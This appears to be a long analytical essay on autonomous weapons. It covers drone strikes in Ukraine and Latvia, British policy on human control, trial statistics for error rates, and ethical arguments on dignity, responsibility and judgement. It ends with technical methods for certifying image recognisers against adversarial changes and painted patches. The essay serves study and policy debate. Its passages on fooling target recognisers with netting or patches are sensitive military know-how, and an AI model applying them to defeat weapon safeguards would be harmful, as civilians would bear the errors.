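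Reports differ on whether the fatal drone carried such a computer. The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones, while Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* also places one in the drone that killed the three civilians. That drone had no antenna and no radio signal, so probably nobody was steering it at the end. Its intended target is less certain, because the drone never reached one.

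If the reconstruction is right, the recogniser may not have made a mistake. The drone hit the wrong place because it could not fly around a building, and even a demanding certificate for its image recognition would not have covered that. Cummings's design layer would have to include navigation, obstacle avoidance and the fuse. People had also chosen the petrol station beforehand, a decision that belongs to her strategic layer and that no test of the drone could make lawful.

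An accident in Latvia may show a related failure. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck a Latvian one. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had also discussed the theory that the drones locked on to the Latvian site by themselves, possibly after jamming had confused them. If so, the software may have correctly recognised an oil facility but attacked it in the wrong country.

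### The British debate

Weeks after the Latvian accident, British ministers were publicly discussing whether a person must always choose the target. A policy published in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Al Carns, armed forces minister in Keir Starmer's government, told the Financial Times in late May that there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to remove that person when required. He said adversaries would not observe the same limit, and insisted his position was consistent with existing policy.

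He may have been right, since the policy is broad. According to Reader.gr's *Ανησυχία για τα AI drones*, it lets people exercise control by setting a system's operating parameters. On that reading, a commander who sets an area, a time and a list of target types has already provided the required involvement, and Cummings's scheme could comply without anyone reviewing individual targets. Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, called the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The criticism is fair at least in that the same words can cover both a person who approves each strike and one who approves none.

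A former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued for relaxing human control on humanitarian grounds. According to Reader.gr, citing the Guardian, he said that relying on people in split-second warfare would probably cause much more collateral damage than using machines under some form of human supervision. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, replied that AI processes data and is incapable of judgement. Trials could in principle test the former GCHQ head's prediction about casualties, but Cole's objection would stand even if the machines made fewer mistakes.

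Since Carns spoke, Andy Burnham has replaced Starmer and Wes Streeting is now defence secretary, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Cole and Wilkinson report that spending is rising, with more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, and want mandatory testing to accompany it. But ministers have not announced an end to the 2022 policy. Defence minister Luke Pollard repeated in a parliamentary answer, reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement.

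### How many clean trials are enough

Cummings's standard depends on measuring a weapon's error rate. Suppose testers run n independent trials and the weapon makes no mistakes. Its true error rate, p, could still be above zero, because a weapon that seldom errs will often pass a short test without error. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher error rate would make a clean run even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

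To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even if all ten drones near Bakhmut had hit lawful targets, the true error rate could still have been as high as 26%.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand video frames from 100 flights may amount to little more than 100 trials, because frames from one flight share the same light, terrain and vehicles. The upper bound would then be about 3% instead of 0.1%. The result also covers only the conditions tested. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of almost one in ten in snow. An army that wanted the 1-in-1,000 assurance for each of ten combinations of weather and terrain would need about 30,000 error-free trials, and would have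 to start again after retraining the model.

A low error rate per object can still produce many wrongful attacks. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, a recogniser might find 90% of the military vehicles and mislabel one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Of every 100,000 vehicles, it would correctly nominate 900 and wrongly nominate 99, so about one attack in ten would strike civilians. A certifying authority should therefore state whether its error rate is per object seen or per attack made, and what share of the traffic it assumed to be military.

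### Which people the weapon must beat

Showing that a weapon is "better than a human" also requires a human error rate, which depends heavily on which people testers choose. If operators misidentify one target in 100, about 300 trials without an error are enough to show that the weapon does better. If a planning team with several days and several sources errs once in 10,000, the weapon needs about 30,000. Those numbers assume that testers already know the human rate exactly, and they need more trials if they have to measure both rates. For example, if people err in 1% of cases and the machine in 0.5%, testers would need roughly 3,700 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

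The F-15 pilots of 1994 would be a poor baseline, because comparing a machine's average in trials with a notorious human failure favours the machine. Cummings's phrase "similar circumstances" suggests giving the human and the machine the same scenes, information and time. That is a fair test of recognition, but it can mislead a commander, because people can sometimes change the circumstances by waiting, asking a colleague or moving the drone for a better view. People in the trial should be free to do these things whenever the real mission would allow it. The comparison should also include a person working with the machine, since a weapon that beats an unaided pilot may still do worse than a pilot with a good recogniser. If the enemy has jammed a drone's link, no human pilot is available, so the proper comparison is with calling off the attack or using another weapon.

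Errors of judgement are harder to score than errors of recognition. Cummings wants the weapon to respect the rules of engagement and respond to unexpected events better than people do. Testers can establish whether a vehicle was a truck, but they may disagree about whether an attack should have stopped when a second vehicle drove up behind the first.

### An enemy who adapts

The 3/n calculation is valid only if the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet in use, and an enemy will try to make them unrepresentative. Suppose a recogniser fails only when a vehicle carries a certain pattern of netting, which occurs by chance in one scene in 5,000. It would probably pass a test of 3,000 trials. Once the enemy discovers this, it may add the netting to every vehicle, and the error rate in combat could approach 100% although the software has not changed. Disguises fool people too, but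 operators differ from one another and can warn their colleagues. A thousand drones with identical software will share the weakness until someone updates them.

Civilians can suffer even when the enemy only wants to hide. If soldiers disguise their trucks as bakers' vans, an army may retrain its recogniser to flag bakers' vans as possible military vehicles, which puts real bakers at greater risk. Testers should employ a team to play the enemy, but the results, unlike a robustness certificate, cover only the tricks the team thinks of.

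Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, raises a further difficulty in the Homeland Security News Wire article. A weapon that kept learning in combat would gradually become different from the one officials had approved, and an enemy could influence what it learned. Most current systems are static, meaning they stop learning before deployment, and Areej notes that neither of the attacks in Ukraine involved a system that learned in combat. An army could avoid the problem by forbidding learning after approval, but the recogniser would then fall behind the enemy's latest disguise.

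The obvious remedy is to make approvals expire quickly and renew them with evidence from use, which requires a record of what the weapon saw and attacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that when drones fly behind enemy lines without a communications link, nobody may be able to establish what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. A one-way drone usually destroys its memory along with its target. Armies are therefore likely to get the least evidence about whether the certification still holds from the missions where they most want to do without the reviewer.

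## The case that a person must decide whatever the guarantees show

Suppose an army had solved every problem of evidence that Cummings's proposal raises, and tests in snow, at night and against a cunning enemy had confirmed that its weapon misidentified fewer targets than any human team. Many people would still object to letting the weapon attack without a person's decision. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with independent experts, separates objections based on the limits of the technology from those that would remain however well it worked. The ICRC notes that a weapon could be highly reliable in attacking combatants and still raise concerns about human agency and dignity.

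Critics base these lasting objections mainly on dignity, responsibility and judgement. A better machine would resolve much of the objection about responsibility, part of the one about judgement, and almost none of the one about dignity.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity concerns how someone comes to die, as well as whether they do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A killing in war can be right only if someone who grasps what killing is has decided on it.
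2. An autonomous weapon does not grasp what killing is, and nobody else decides that this particular person should die.
3. A killing by an autonomous weapon is therefore wrong, even if the target is lawful and the weapon has made no mistake.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Geneva talks in 2016 that autonomous weapons reduce people to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases the argument on a relationship between people. According to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021), he holds that even enemies must acknowledge each other as persons, and that a decision to kill has to be compatible with that. When a weapon chooses the target, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die, and Sparrow finds this absence of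 human intention "profoundly disrespectful".

One objection is that a missile does not grasp what killing is either. Sparrow's supporters can fairly easily reply that the person who fires a missile at a barracks has made the decision and the missile only carries it out. Mines are a harder case for them, because a soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. The ICRC accepts that this could count as a primitive form of delegating the decision to kill. Anyone who holds the first premise should therefore object to mines on grounds of dignity. Many governments have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they harm civilians, so the ban is poor evidence that the dignity argument persuaded them.

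Artillery raises the same difficulty, because its crews seldom know who is under the shells. If the first premise requires a decision about each individual, much ordinary warfare violates it. A weaker version would require only that someone decide to attack a particular group at a particular time and place. Artillery crews can meet that requirement, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone against one column of vehicles for ten minutes might meet it too.

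Susanne Burri, another philosopher, rejects the charge of disrespect. She compares the weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Her comparison also leaves out the people who release the weapon. If a lion mauled a passer-by, people would blame whoever opened the cage rather than the lion.

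The best reply is that civilians who would survive only if the weapon acted alone might reasonably care more about living than about who made the decision. There would be five such people if attacks with human review killed ten civilians and a more accurate weapon acting alone killed five. The ICRC answers that claims of lower civilian harm are contentious and depend on the context, whereas the concern about dignity applies everywhere. But the fact that this concern applies everywhere doesn't show that it outweighs five lives.

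This reply is weaker for enemy soldiers, because the weapon is meant to kill them and greater accuracy will not save them. The ICRC considers dignity especially relevant between combatants, so the two sides are partly talking about different people. An army might have to choose between a more respectful way of killing soldiers and fewer dead civilians. In that case, dignity looks like a serious reason for human review, but not one that settles the matter however many civilian lives are at stake.

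People also do not always give the recognition that Sparrow wants. Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. A frightened gunner who fires at a shape in the dust has not acknowledged anybody's personhood. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which favours such weapons, reports an engineering student's suggestion that if remote screens dehumanise drone operators, the solution might be to remove the operators. The essay disputes that screens have this effect, since operators may watch a target for hours and come to know the family. If so, how long a reviewer watches matters a great deal to the argument from dignity.

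### Responsibility

Sparrow's other argument, from 2007, concerns blame. He reasoned by elimination:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for an attack if they warned the army that the weapon would choose targets in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for a choice that he or she could neither foresee nor control.
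4. The machine cannot answer for anything, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. An army may therefore not use a weapon with this degree of autonomy.

Philosophers call the lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap. The argument from this gap applies best to a weapon that keeps behaving in ways its makers didn't expect, and much less to Phalanx, whose crew knows roughly what it will shoot at.

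In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a kind of control that would close the gap. They began with "guidance control", a concept from the philosophy of free will. Devitt (2021) explains in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it beforehand, change course for ethical reasons and reach the decision by their own thinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this concept into two conditions for a whole system of people and machines.

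- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the presence of a family is a reason not to attack a truck, then it must make a difference to whether the system attacks.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

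Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and approval does not guarantee that either is met. If the reviewer in the baker's truck case approves the nomination without noticing the mattresses, the review does not improve tracking. Tracing fails if neither the reviewer nor anyone else involved in the decision knew that the recogniser does badly in snow. A weapon that reliably held fire when a family appeared could satisfy both conditions without a reviewer, provided the commander who launched it understood its limits.

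Certification by testing can therefore help with both tracking and tracing. Trials can measure whether a weapon responds to the reasons that testers think to include, and good records of those trials give a commander the knowledge that tracing requires. Opponents object that autonomous weapons cannot track the reasoning that distinction and proportionality demand, or adapt when the morally relevant facts change. Devitt reports this objection but also describes a projectile that could abort its mission when a child walks into the target building. Such a projectile would track the attacker's reasons better than an ordinary shell, which nobody can call back. The objection concerns how well the machines perform, and it may well be right about current ones.

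The main reply to Sparrow is that commanders and designers can be responsible for the decision to deploy. Burri argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame for what follows. Johannes Himmelreich gives a more exact account, in which a commander controls an outcome if some available order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur without that order. The outcome can be a probability, so a commander might control whether a village faces a 1-in-1,000 risk of a mistaken attack.

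Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders must then know whether the battlefield resembles the situation they expect. This becomes harder as the surroundings get more crowded and the weapon stays active for longer. The Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's radar-seeking Harpy, can search for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy could move a radar next to a school. If the weapon then attacked, the commander could plausibly plead ignorance, and so could the engineers and the officials who had reviewed it. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think compensation from the state would solve this, because paying for damage is different from holding a person accountable for a wrong.

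Their objection is strong against long missions in changing surroundings. It is much weaker against a ten-minute mission with a well-measured error rate, because a commander who knows the risk can answer for accepting it, as artillery officers do. To that extent, better guarantees narrow the responsibility gap, but they do not let the commander explain why a particular person died. The ICRC distinguishes a causal explanation, such as that a man matched the target signature, from a reason that would justify killing him in those circumstances. Relatives may feel owed such a reason. Human decisions do not always provide one either. For example, the best explanation anyone could give the families of the journalists killed in Belgrade was that the coordinates were wrong.

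### Judgement

The argument from judgement starts from the claim that whether to kill someone can depend on details that nobody could list in advance. A weapon that acts alone can respond only to what its makers wrote or trained into it. A person must therefore look at the actual situation and decide.

Soldiers, for example, have no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC points out that some governments read a white flag as surrender and others only as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it, and a badly wounded soldier may wave incoherently from pain. A civilian's protection from attack can also depend on intent, even between two acts that could look identical on video. A man who steals weapons from a base to sell for himself keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes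 part in hostilities.

Mercy raises a different problem. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, has described an Afghan girl herding goats who circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. As Devitt retells the story, the team did not shoot her, although a weapon programmed to kill might have classified her as a legal target. The soldiers already knew what she was doing, but they did not think it right to kill her.

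Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own experience to defend human judgement. In August 2009 he was with a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

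He concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He argues that AI may cope in open ocean or at high altitude, but that in a ruined street a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks soldiers can infer intent from behaviour and social cues in a way that a system comparing patterns cannot.

His account is honest and valuable testimony about the pressure of such decisions, but it does not prove his conclusion. In the case he knows best, human judgement failed even though several trained people agreed. He accepts that a system which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which supports giving people better machines. The case also shows a weakness of human review, since a reviewer who sees several sources agree will probably approve the attack, as he did. His account is stronger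 evidence about responsibility, because somebody was there to say at once that the decision had been his.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has made the best-known reply to the argument from judgement. He points to a US Army survey of soldiers in Iraq, many of whom admitted to war crimes or had seen them, and argues that a machine need only behave better than the average soldier. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it does not need to protect itself, its makers can programme it to hold fire when in doubt. His design would block an attack unless the machine found that every applicable law and rule of engagement permitted it. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* takes as an example the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in October 2015. A drone of Arkin's design, supplied with the hospital's coordinates as a protected place, would not have fired unless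 a person had overridden it.

That is an advantage, and engineers could support it with a formal guarantee about protected areas. But holding fire in doubt works only if the machine detects its own uncertainty. If a recogniser wrongly labels the baker's truck with high confidence, the rule will not make the machine hold fire. Arkin's rule would not have protected the girl with the goats either, because the soldiers were not in doubt about what she was doing. His reply therefore handles cases of doubt better than cases of mercy, and in cases of surrender it depends on whether the machine can recognise the gesture.

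The essay concedes that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, and proposes machines that learn habits of moral response from experience, much as children do. Arkin himself objects that nobody could reliably predict what such a machine would do or reconstruct its reasons. The essay answers that people are also unpredictable and often invent their reasons afterwards. That comparison may be fair, but unpredictability is still a problem for anyone who wants guarantees. The more open-ended a machine's judgement became, the harder it would be for engineers to state in advance what they had to prove about it.

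Some critics also doubt that the absence of emotion makes killing more humane. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, and argues that there are limits on how far people should systematise killing. Anger explains some atrocities, but others required calm people following a procedure. The objection also applies to human review, because a reviewer who works through a queue of nominations is part of the procedure and may feel nothing about each one.

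Defenders of autonomy prefer to argue about results. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that the Geneva talks focus on reducing mistaken attacks instead of on human control as such. This is sensible for misidentified vehicles, because everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. It works less well for mercy, because if the girl was a lawful target, neither sparing her nor killing her would count as a mistaken attack.

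### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini use each of these arguments to define a role for people. To prevent unlawful attacks, a person should act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive harm. To close the responsibility gap, a person should serve as what they call an accountability attractor, someone who can justly be held responsible if the weapon does wrong. To respect dignity, a person should act as a moral agent, so that a person and not a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

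Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think one form of control suits every weapon. The Dutch government has favoured control at the planning stage, much as Deveraux (2026) does, but they consider this too permissive for targets that appear after launch. They consider a ban on all autonomy too strict, since it would rule out Phalanx and Iron Dome. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* adapts a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. Combined with the exceptions in their 2021 article, the scale gives the following scheme.

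| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for example for targets people chose during planning, or in deserts and at sea where no civilians are present |
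| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | By agreed exception, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects such as missiles |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless tight limits on area and time make the choice of target reliably traceable to a person |

States would agree on each exception as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would give the required level. Learned recognition and loitering count in favour of L1 or L2 because they make a weapon less predictable.

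A reviewer who approves or rejects a certified nomination works at L3. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would normally require at least L2 for the drone over the road, which uses learned recognition to look for occupied vehicles among civilian traffic, so pairing guarantees with this kind of review would not be enough. Choosing differs from approving because a reviewer shown a single vehicle can simply agree, without making the comparison that choosing among several would require.

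They add that armed forces sometimes reach similar conclusions on their own. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, within an area its operator had set. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

Whether an L3 reviewer can fill the three roles depends on the job the army gives that reviewer. As a fail-safe, the reviewer can help catch errors that are visible on the screen. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite recognisers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which few people would do. But when an error is less obvious, a reviewer who sees only the image the machine misclassified may well make the same mistake.

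Recording the reviewer's name in the log makes them accountable on paper, but holding them accountable fairly is harder. Suppose the display marks the baker's truck "certified", referring only to a robustness certificate, and the reviewer thinks a commander has confirmed the target. If the reviewer approves the attack and the family dies, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the display and whoever trained the reviewer to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to receive understandable information about how the machine processed its data, an explanation of why it recommends a target, and training in its limits. Without these, the reviewer takes blame that other people deserve. Even with them, the commander should answer for the decision to use the system, and the certifying officials for the error rate they published.

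The role of moral agent is the most demanding, and guarantees about the machine contribute least to it. A reviewer who confirms, as instructed, that a vehicle is a military truck has checked a classification but has not necessarily decided that the people inside should die. The ICRC observes that a person controlling a weapon can decline to attack even when the target matches the signature and is lawful. A reviewer acting as a moral agent needs the same freedom. One practical test is whether the army would accept "the target was lawful and I chose not to attack" as an explanation. Better certification might make that harder to say, because a commander who knows the system made no mistakes in 3,000 trials may see a refusal as the reviewer's error.

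### Weapons that target people

The case for human decision is strongest where the target is a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In 2021, the ICRC justified this position on ethical and legal grounds, to safeguard humanity and to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. In a 2018 report, it had already found the concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility most acute for these weapons. It also doubted that anyone could write a usable target profile for "enemy combatant", since the profile would have to exclude anyone who was surrendering or wounded, and a person's status can change at any moment.

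The ICRC's 2026 paper reaches the same recommendation on legal grounds alone. It argues that a ban would fit present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects, and would work best if adopted before autonomous weapons aimed at people exist. That opportunity may already be passing, given the reports about the Saker Scout and the test near Bakhmut.

Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) bases its case more directly on dignity. It defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. An autonomous weapon does this when it matches a person to a target profile. The paper also questions what data the makers used to build the profile, and how a user could know who fits it. It mentions the fear that a weapon might treat a disabled person's assistive device as a sign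 of a threat. Better training data could prevent that mistake, but it would not answer the objection to reducing people to data.

Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, considers bans counterproductive. He argues that well-designed weapons used by experienced operators could make the use of force more ethical, and so serve the aims of the people who want to prohibit them. His argument is strongest for civilians, if the weapons are as accurate as he expects. It is weaker for soldiers trying to surrender, unless designers can also make the weapons recognise them.

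A further difficulty is that weapons aimed at objects also kill people. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank with four soldiers inside but not the same four soldiers after they had climbed out. The argument from judgement partly supports this distinction, because a tank remains a military object whereas soldiers on foot may be surrendering. The argument from dignity hardly supports it, because nobody decided that those four should die in either case. The ICRC acknowledged in 2018 that ethical concerns might limit weapons aimed at objects too, depending on the danger to people. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat inhabited vehicles the same way as people, which is more consistent but would restrict many more weapons.

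A ban would also not cover many reviewed attacks on people, because a weapon that must wait for approval does not usually count as autonomous. Yet the software that nominates a person has already reduced that person to data, and Stop Killer Robots' own definition of digital dehumanisation covers data that people use to make decisions. In 2018 the ICRC was similarly concerned that relying too heavily on an algorithm's output would leave the human decision that follows with little meaning, particularly when nobody checks that output against other sources before authorising an attack.

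## What a robustness certificate proves about a recognised target

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's label for one image stays the same under every change to that image up to a stated size. The certificate covers only the classification step of the engagement, not the detection before it or the approval after it.

To state that size, engineers need a way to measure how far apart two images are. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognisers, is a list of 150,528 numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Software often scales these numbers so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended from three dimensions to 150,528. A certificate that seems strong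 in one measure can be very weak in the other.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size because it does not depend on the network's inner workings. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method turns an existing classifier into a "smoothed" one, which returns the label the original gives most often to noisy copies of the image. The method has four steps.

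1. **Add noise.** The software copies the image and adds a random amount to each of its numbers. The amounts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ (sigma). A larger σ means more noise.
2. **Count the answers.** The original classifier labels the noisy copy. The software repeats this many times with fresh noise and counts how often each label comes up.
3. **Bound the top two probabilities.** Call the most common label A and the runner-up B. Then pA is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy label A, and pB is the same for label B. The counts only estimate these probabilities, so the software uses a cautious lower limit for pA and a cautious upper limit for pB.
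4. **Compute the radius.** The certified radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. By the theorem, the smoothed classifier gives label A to every image whose ℓ2 distance from the original is less than R.

Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which may lower the probability of label A. For the proof, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, the classifier for which this probability falls most. That classifier divides all possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. For it, an alteration of size D lowers the probability of A from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − D/σ). If there are only two labels, the smoothed answer cannot change until this probability reaches one half, which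 happens when D equals σΦ⁻¹(pA). The general formula gives the same value when pB is 1 − pA. Since the probability falls no further for any other classifier, the result holds for all of them.

In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to set the lower limit on pA. They set pB to 1 − pA. If the lower limit on pA was one half or less, the software abstained, and a weapon could be designed to call a person when this happens. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false because of random sampling error.

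### How large an alteration the radius allows

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, and multiplying by σ/2 gives a radius of about 0.64.

If an enemy spread an alteration of that size evenly over the image, each of the 150,528 numbers would change by 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.0017. This is less than half a level on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, too little for an ordinary image file to record. If the enemy instead concentrated the alteration in one place, switching a single colour value in one pixel from black to full brightness would be a change of 1.0, which already exceeds the radius of 0.64.

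A painted patch is much larger than either. If it covers 2% of the image, it alters about 3,000 numbers, and to stay within the radius it could change each by only about three grey levels. Paint that contrasted with the truck might change them by 100 levels, which would put the altered image more than 30 times the radius from the original.

A more confident classifier doesn't increase the radius much. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the test establishes only that pA is above roughly 0.9999, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5, that is 1.9, or slightly more than one grey level spread evenly across the image. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but also obscures the truck.

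Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies out to a given radius, was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Even a guarantee against changes of up to two grey levels in every colour value requires a radius of about 3.0 at this image size.

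Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At that speed, one computer would need about 15 days to certify the 12,000 targets that Ukraine's Avengers can identify in a week. However, the noisy copies are independent, which lets many processors share the work. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that replaces much of the sampling with calculation and is nearly ten times faster.

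Engineers can also use classifiers that were never trained on noisy images. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each copy before the classifier labels it. The proof still holds because it applies to the diffusion model and classifier as one unit. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images differ more from the originals as the noise increases, which makes the classifier less accurate. They retrained the classifier on the noise that confused it most, and certified accuracy rose.

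*LipNeXt* (2026) rejects smoothing for security-critical uses because even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high and lowering it requires many more noisy copies. At 12,000 certified targets a week, that rate would permit an average of 12 false certificates. But the formula suggests that, with the same 100,000 copies, lowering the permitted failure rate to one in a million would shrink the largest possible radius by less than 5%. Smoothing's computing time is a better reason to prefer the alternative in *LipNeXt*, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This method yields a certificate without sampling and now works on networks with billions of parameters.

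### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each layer of a network could produce. The software starts with a range for each pixel, such as the recorded brightness plus or minus two grey levels. It calculates the first layer's possible outputs, uses those ranges as inputs to the second layer, and continues to the last. If the lowest possible score for "truck" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no alteration within the starting ranges can change the answer. The method doesn't use sampling, so the result needs no allowance for sampling error.

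The ranges grow too wide. Suppose two pixels each have a value between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons both compute the first pixel's value minus the second's. Both outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the result is always zero, but software that tracks only ranges would allow anything from −0.4 to 0.4. Better tools also track how the numbers depend on each other. When the ranges are still too wide, these tools split the problem into cases and check each one, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

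*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy is lost when a network must be certified. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case-splitting on graphics processors. Kaulen used it on six networks that he had trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, the best network labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and was both correct and certified against changes of two grey levels for 66.0%. For changes of eight levels, the best network, which was trained for that larger change, labelled 57.2% correctly and was both correct and certified for 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, certified accuracy was about 28% for changes of a single grey level.

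The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. For one network, it left 14% of the images undecided. Bound propagation works much better on small networks, such as the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance controllers, which have five inputs and 300 neurons. It can prove properties of these controllers over a whole range of flight situations, not only around a single example.

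A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In the competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked the counterexample needed to support it. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 such results, while the winner had one and solved 3,164 problems. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that separate software can check, and an army that relied on certificates should ask for such proofs too.

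### Certificates for patches and object detectors

A different kind of certificate covers painted or printed patches. It assumes a limit on the patch's area but not on how much the patch changes each pixel. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, prepares a set of blank masks such that at least one completely hides a patch of the assumed size, wherever the patch is. The software then applies two masks at a time to the image and checks that every masked copy gets the same label, such as "truck".

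If an enemy adds a patch, one of the masks hides it, and adding any second mask to that one still gives "truck". A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce "bus", but one of the second masks will then hide the patch and change the answer back to "truck". PatchCleanser accepts a disputed label only if it stays the same under every second mask, so no single patch of the assumed size can make it accept a wrong label.

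Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared PatchCleanser with their own faster method, CertMask, which needs only one round of masking. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% and CertMask 75.5%. For a 3% patch, the figures were 59.0% and 74.0%. Both methods labelled about 84% of unaltered images correctly, almost as many as the same network without any defence.

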